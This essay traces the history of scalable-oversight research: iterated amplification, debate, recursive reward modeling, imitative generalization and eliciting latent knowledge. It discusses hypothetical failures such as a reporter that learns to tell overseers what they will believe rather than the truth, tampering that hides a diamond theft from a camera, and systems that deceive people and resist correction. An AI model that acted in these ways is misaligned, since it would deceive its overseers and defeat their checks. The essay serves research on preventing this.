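Christiano answered that he also thought perfect imitation was implausible and that he did not rely on it. He planned to use a smarter overseer that could look inside a weaker agent and notice hidden side effects, along with methods for finding rare situations where an agent would behave badly. If both worked, a poor imitation would be less useful but not dangerous. He thought both problems were hard, and said he would be largely convinced that he was "doomed" if either proved impossible to solve.

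This answers the worry about accumulating differences, but it makes amplification depend on two more unsolved problems. Yudkowsky concluded that the method could not produce a safe and powerful AI system unless developers already had one. He still recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use. Christiano thought the competing approaches would run into the same difficulties.

### The translation example

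Christiano later emphasized a different problem. In a 2021 comment on his post *My research methodology*, he wrote that until mid-2017 he thought it plausible that something like iterated amplification would work without too many big changes, but by early 2018 he thought it needed more fundamental extra ingredients. This was around the time of Yudkowsky's critique, but Christiano does not mention the critique as a reason.

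His example was a model that has learned to translate a language from a billion sentences paired with their translations. Suppose an overseer who doesn't know the language wants to check the model's interpretation of one word. In amplification, she would need copies of the model to examine the sentences and report what they show. She could give half of the sentences to each of two copies, and each copy could divide its half again, until every piece was small enough to read.

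Each copy then has to report what it found, and these reports are enormous. A simple table of how often each of 50,000 words in one language appears opposite each of 50,000 words in the other has 2.5 billion entries, and a good translation also depends on phrases and context. The model can't memorize all of these reports, and it can't regenerate them for each question, because going through the data once takes a million copies if each reads 1,000 sentences. A model trained directly on the sentences avoids this problem because training keeps the conclusions and discards the intermediate results that would justify them.

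The overseer must therefore choose between a translator she can't check and a tree of questions that is far too slow. Christiano first hoped the tree could do the learning itself. He later came to think that amplification could at best provide well-considered starting beliefs, which some other process would have to update using the data.

He added that amplification and debate probably both fail on very large trees, even if a model can memorize them, because of the kind of hidden flaws he and Barnes had described. He thought this should have been obvious in advance, but so many parts of the proposal might have been broken that he had not given each one enough attention.

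Christiano wrote that it was not "super obvious" that amplification couldn't work, and that nobody had yet written up very clean arguments against it. Debate's critics had a method for constructing an argument that beats an honest debater, which gave theorists a precise flaw to fix. The translation example is persuasive, but it gave theorists who wanted to rescue amplification a much vaguer problem to solve.

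### Where the work went next

Christiano (2020) named the general problem in *Inaccessible Information*. Information is accessible if people can check it, or if a model trained on things they can check would also get it right. People can check whether a machine breaks tomorrow, for example, but a model might predict the breakdown from damage inside a part that nobody can inspect. If developers train the model to answer questions about the damage, it may learn to give whichever answer it predicts will please them. This can be easier to learn than reporting the information behind its prediction, and it scores at least as well in training.

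Christiano did not think that developers could do without such information, because competitors would use it. He compared developers who did without it to a company that bases every decision on things it can easily measure, and so lets its software become unmaintainable and uses up its customers' goodwill. He expected that amplification's tree of questions would never produce some knowledge, and that the trained model would therefore never acquire it. Even so, he called amplification "by far our best concrete alignment strategy to scale up", and told a reader that he had not become more pessimistic about it.

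Imitative generalization, which he also proposed in 2020, tries to put what a model learns into a form that people can use. As *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* explains, an overseer who lacks the model's knowledge may approve plans that look good but have serious consequences. Ordinary training looks for any network that predicts the data, even if nobody can understand it. Imitative generalization looks for a set of notes, z, that would let a person predict the data. It tries to make this sum as large as possible:

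log P(z) + log P(data | z)

The first term measures how plausible the person finds the notes, and the second measures how well she predicts the data using them. AI assistants can help her with both. For the translation model, the notes might be a dictionary and a grammar. She makes the predictions herself, so the notes have to contain whatever makes the predictions good. If the model instead made the predictions and explained them, the explanations could leave out how it actually made them.

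*Notes on Learning the Prior* points out that many details were missing. One difficulty is that the parts of a very long set of notes can interact in complicated ways, so the overseer can't judge how plausible the notes are by splitting them up.

Christiano also found a case where the method seems to fail. Suppose the best notes describe the world entirely in terms of atoms, along with a way to read the data off the atoms. Adding a note that a camera has been hacked would make the notes less plausible without improving any prediction, so the search leaves it out, although it is what the overseer most needs to know. On reflection he found this version inconsistent, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that includes itself. But he thought the same failure could happen with notes whose concepts are merely unfamiliar.

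Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, dropped the requirement that people understand how the model represents the world. The model can use any representation, as long as developers can get it to answer questions truthfully. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond by predicting what a camera will show and choosing actions based on those predictions. Some actions would let a thief swap the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the picture still looked fine. To predict that picture, the system must in some sense represent the tampering. The researchers wanted to train an extra component, the reporter, to use this information to answer whether the diamond is still there.

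Developers can train the reporter only on cases where people know the answer. It might learn to translate what the system knows into human terms, or to say what a person watching the video would believe. Both strategies give the same answers in every case that people label correctly, so training does not clearly favor honesty. If people label some cases wrongly, training favors the reporter that copies their beliefs. This is the same difficulty as in *Inaccessible Information*, in a form simple enough for other researchers to work on.

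Christiano's organization, ARC, invited them to do so and held a contest. In its report, ARC was optimistic about making significant progress by the end of 2022, either toward a solution or toward understanding why the problem is hard. After the contest, a reviewer of the announcement wrote that, as far as they knew, the problem was still open.

By 2021, Christiano had moved from building a stronger overseer to eliciting a model's knowledge. Amplification still had a small part, since the assistants in imitative generalization could come from amplification or debate, but he was no longer trying to fix it. His 2021 comment also said that there is no clear line between making big changes to an algorithm and inventing a new one. If he had presented imitative generalization as an improved version of amplification, it would count as new theory for amplification, much as prover-estimator debate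 counts as new theory for debate. Eliciting latent knowledge is harder to describe that way, because it does not involve dividing a question into parts.

### What recursive reward modeling assumed

*My research methodology* lists recursive reward modeling among the methods that could fail because of inaccessible information. If an agent A₂ has learned something from data that neither the engineer nor her assistant A₁ can reconstruct, A₁ can't help her judge it.

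Leike and colleagues assume that a system can learn its user's intentions accurately enough, and that evaluating an outcome is often easier than producing it. The recursion also requires each trained helper to be trustworthy enough to help train the next agent.

"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" assumes that for many tasks, evaluating outcomes is easier than producing the right behavior, where "easier" can mean less labor, fewer insights or less computation. In support, it cites the common belief that P and NP are different, which would make some solutions easier to check than to find. It also cites peer review, since judging a research paper usually takes much less work than doing the research.

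The evidence that checking work is easier than doing it is weaker than it looks. Checking a proposed route through every town on a map means testing for one clearly defined property. Practical work can be different. In Yudkowsky's example of a Rubik's Cube program, the user also wants to know that the program does nothing harmful, and checking that could be as hard as writing a safe program herself. Peer reviewers usually take an author's data on trust, and they would do worse against authors who had practiced on thousands of reviewers and learned what gets past them.

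The case for trusting the helpers depends on whether errors stay limited along the chain. Suppose each agent makes mistakes on 1 percent of cases by itself, plus half as many as its helper makes. The error rate then stays below 2 percent, however long the chain. If each agent instead adds one and a half times as many as its helper makes, the ninth agent is wrong about 75 percent of the time. Leike and colleagues suggested that using several helpers at once might limit errors, but they had no theory to predict which of these cases a real chain would resemble.

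Assuming fixed percentages may also be too optimistic. If the bad tables that A₁ misses have something in common, A₂ could learn to approve or produce mostly tables of that kind. A helper that was right 98 percent of the time before training could then be wrong on most of the cases that matter.

### Whether theorists could have repaired it

Recursive reward modeling had some formal theory. Leike and colleagues compared each level of recursion to an extra move in a logical game. Hubinger proved in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) that the method can in principle settle every question in PSPACE, the same class that debate reaches.

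In his proof, the question is what result a long computation gives. The person carries out one step, asks the model for the result of the remaining steps, and scores the model's answer to the original question by how close it is to that result. The model gets the best possible score only if the two match. A model that does this will be right about any computation with one step left, therefore about any with two steps left, and so on.

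The proof turns recursive reward modeling into amplification. The person finds the answer with the model's help before she grades anything, so the proof doesn't depend on evaluation being easier than production. Hubinger's follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, strengthened the result for amplification to EXP, the class of questions that a computer can settle in exponential time. These results describe how much the methods could do under ideal conditions, but they don't test the assumptions that were supposed to make recursive reward modeling practical.

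The main idealization is that the model gets the best possible score. In his survey of proposals, Hubinger had separately discussed what training actually produces, under the heading of inner alignment. A reader of the complexity post objected that no physical machine could be perfect at problems this hard, so an argument that perfect models are safe does not show that real ones are. Another replied that knowing what happens at the optimum is still useful, since people reasonably put more trust in learning algorithms that would find the best solution with unlimited data.

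Debate's 2018 theory had the same limitation until theorists began to study players with limited computing power. Recursive reward modeling would have needed a theorem on how wrong a helper can be before the agent it helps to train becomes unsafe. Without one, a counterexample had no definite claim to refute. If somebody had built a chain of helpers and found that its errors grew, they would have shown that one of the conditions did not hold, which Leike and colleagues had already said was possible.

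### Worst-case and practical standards

In his 2021 comment, Christiano recalled discussing his doubts with colleagues at OpenAI, mainly Irving. He thought Irving was never as worried as he was, partly because Christiano wanted a method that would work in the worst case, while Irving took what Christiano called the more typical view and wanted one good enough to work in practice.

*My research methodology* explains what the worst case means here. Christiano rejects a method if he can think of any plausible way for it to produce an AI system that deliberately deceives people and resists correction, or if the result could not compete with unsafe systems. This lets him work quickly, since it is often easier to imagine one failure than to find out how a method behaves in practice. It also makes his conclusions depend less on what future neural networks turn out to be like. He put the chance of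 finding a method that passes at 25 to 50 percent, and thought practical work should continue in the meantime.

This standard helps explain why Christiano looked for something new, but it does not count against amplification alone. Debate fails it in the same ways, and he stopped working on debate too. He had been able to imagine ways for amplification to fail nearly all along, and by early 2018 he thought it needed fundamental additions. Yet he kept doing applied work at OpenAI for years, including the experiment on summarizing books. In the comment, he denied that he was returning to theory because he had decided the algorithms weren't ready.

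Irving also worked on theory, despite his more practical standard. He wrote a post about the same idea as imitative generalization, and *Notes on Learning the Prior* sets out to explain the problems he raised there. He also worked on prover-estimator debate. He and Christiano differed more in how they responded to a failure than in their interest in theory. Christiano looked for a method that would avoid the failure entirely, while Irving helped change the rules of debate and was willing to accept a guarantee that covered fewer arguments.

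The difference in standards explains least about Leike. In his 2018 paper, he aims for "a minimal viable product" and describes complete trust in an AI system as impossible and unnecessary. He considers it enough to say confidently that new systems are more aligned than current ones. A researcher with that standard could have continued with recursive reward modeling despite everything Christiano had found, as Irving did with debate. That standard also fits Leike's later plan, which did not need a long chain.
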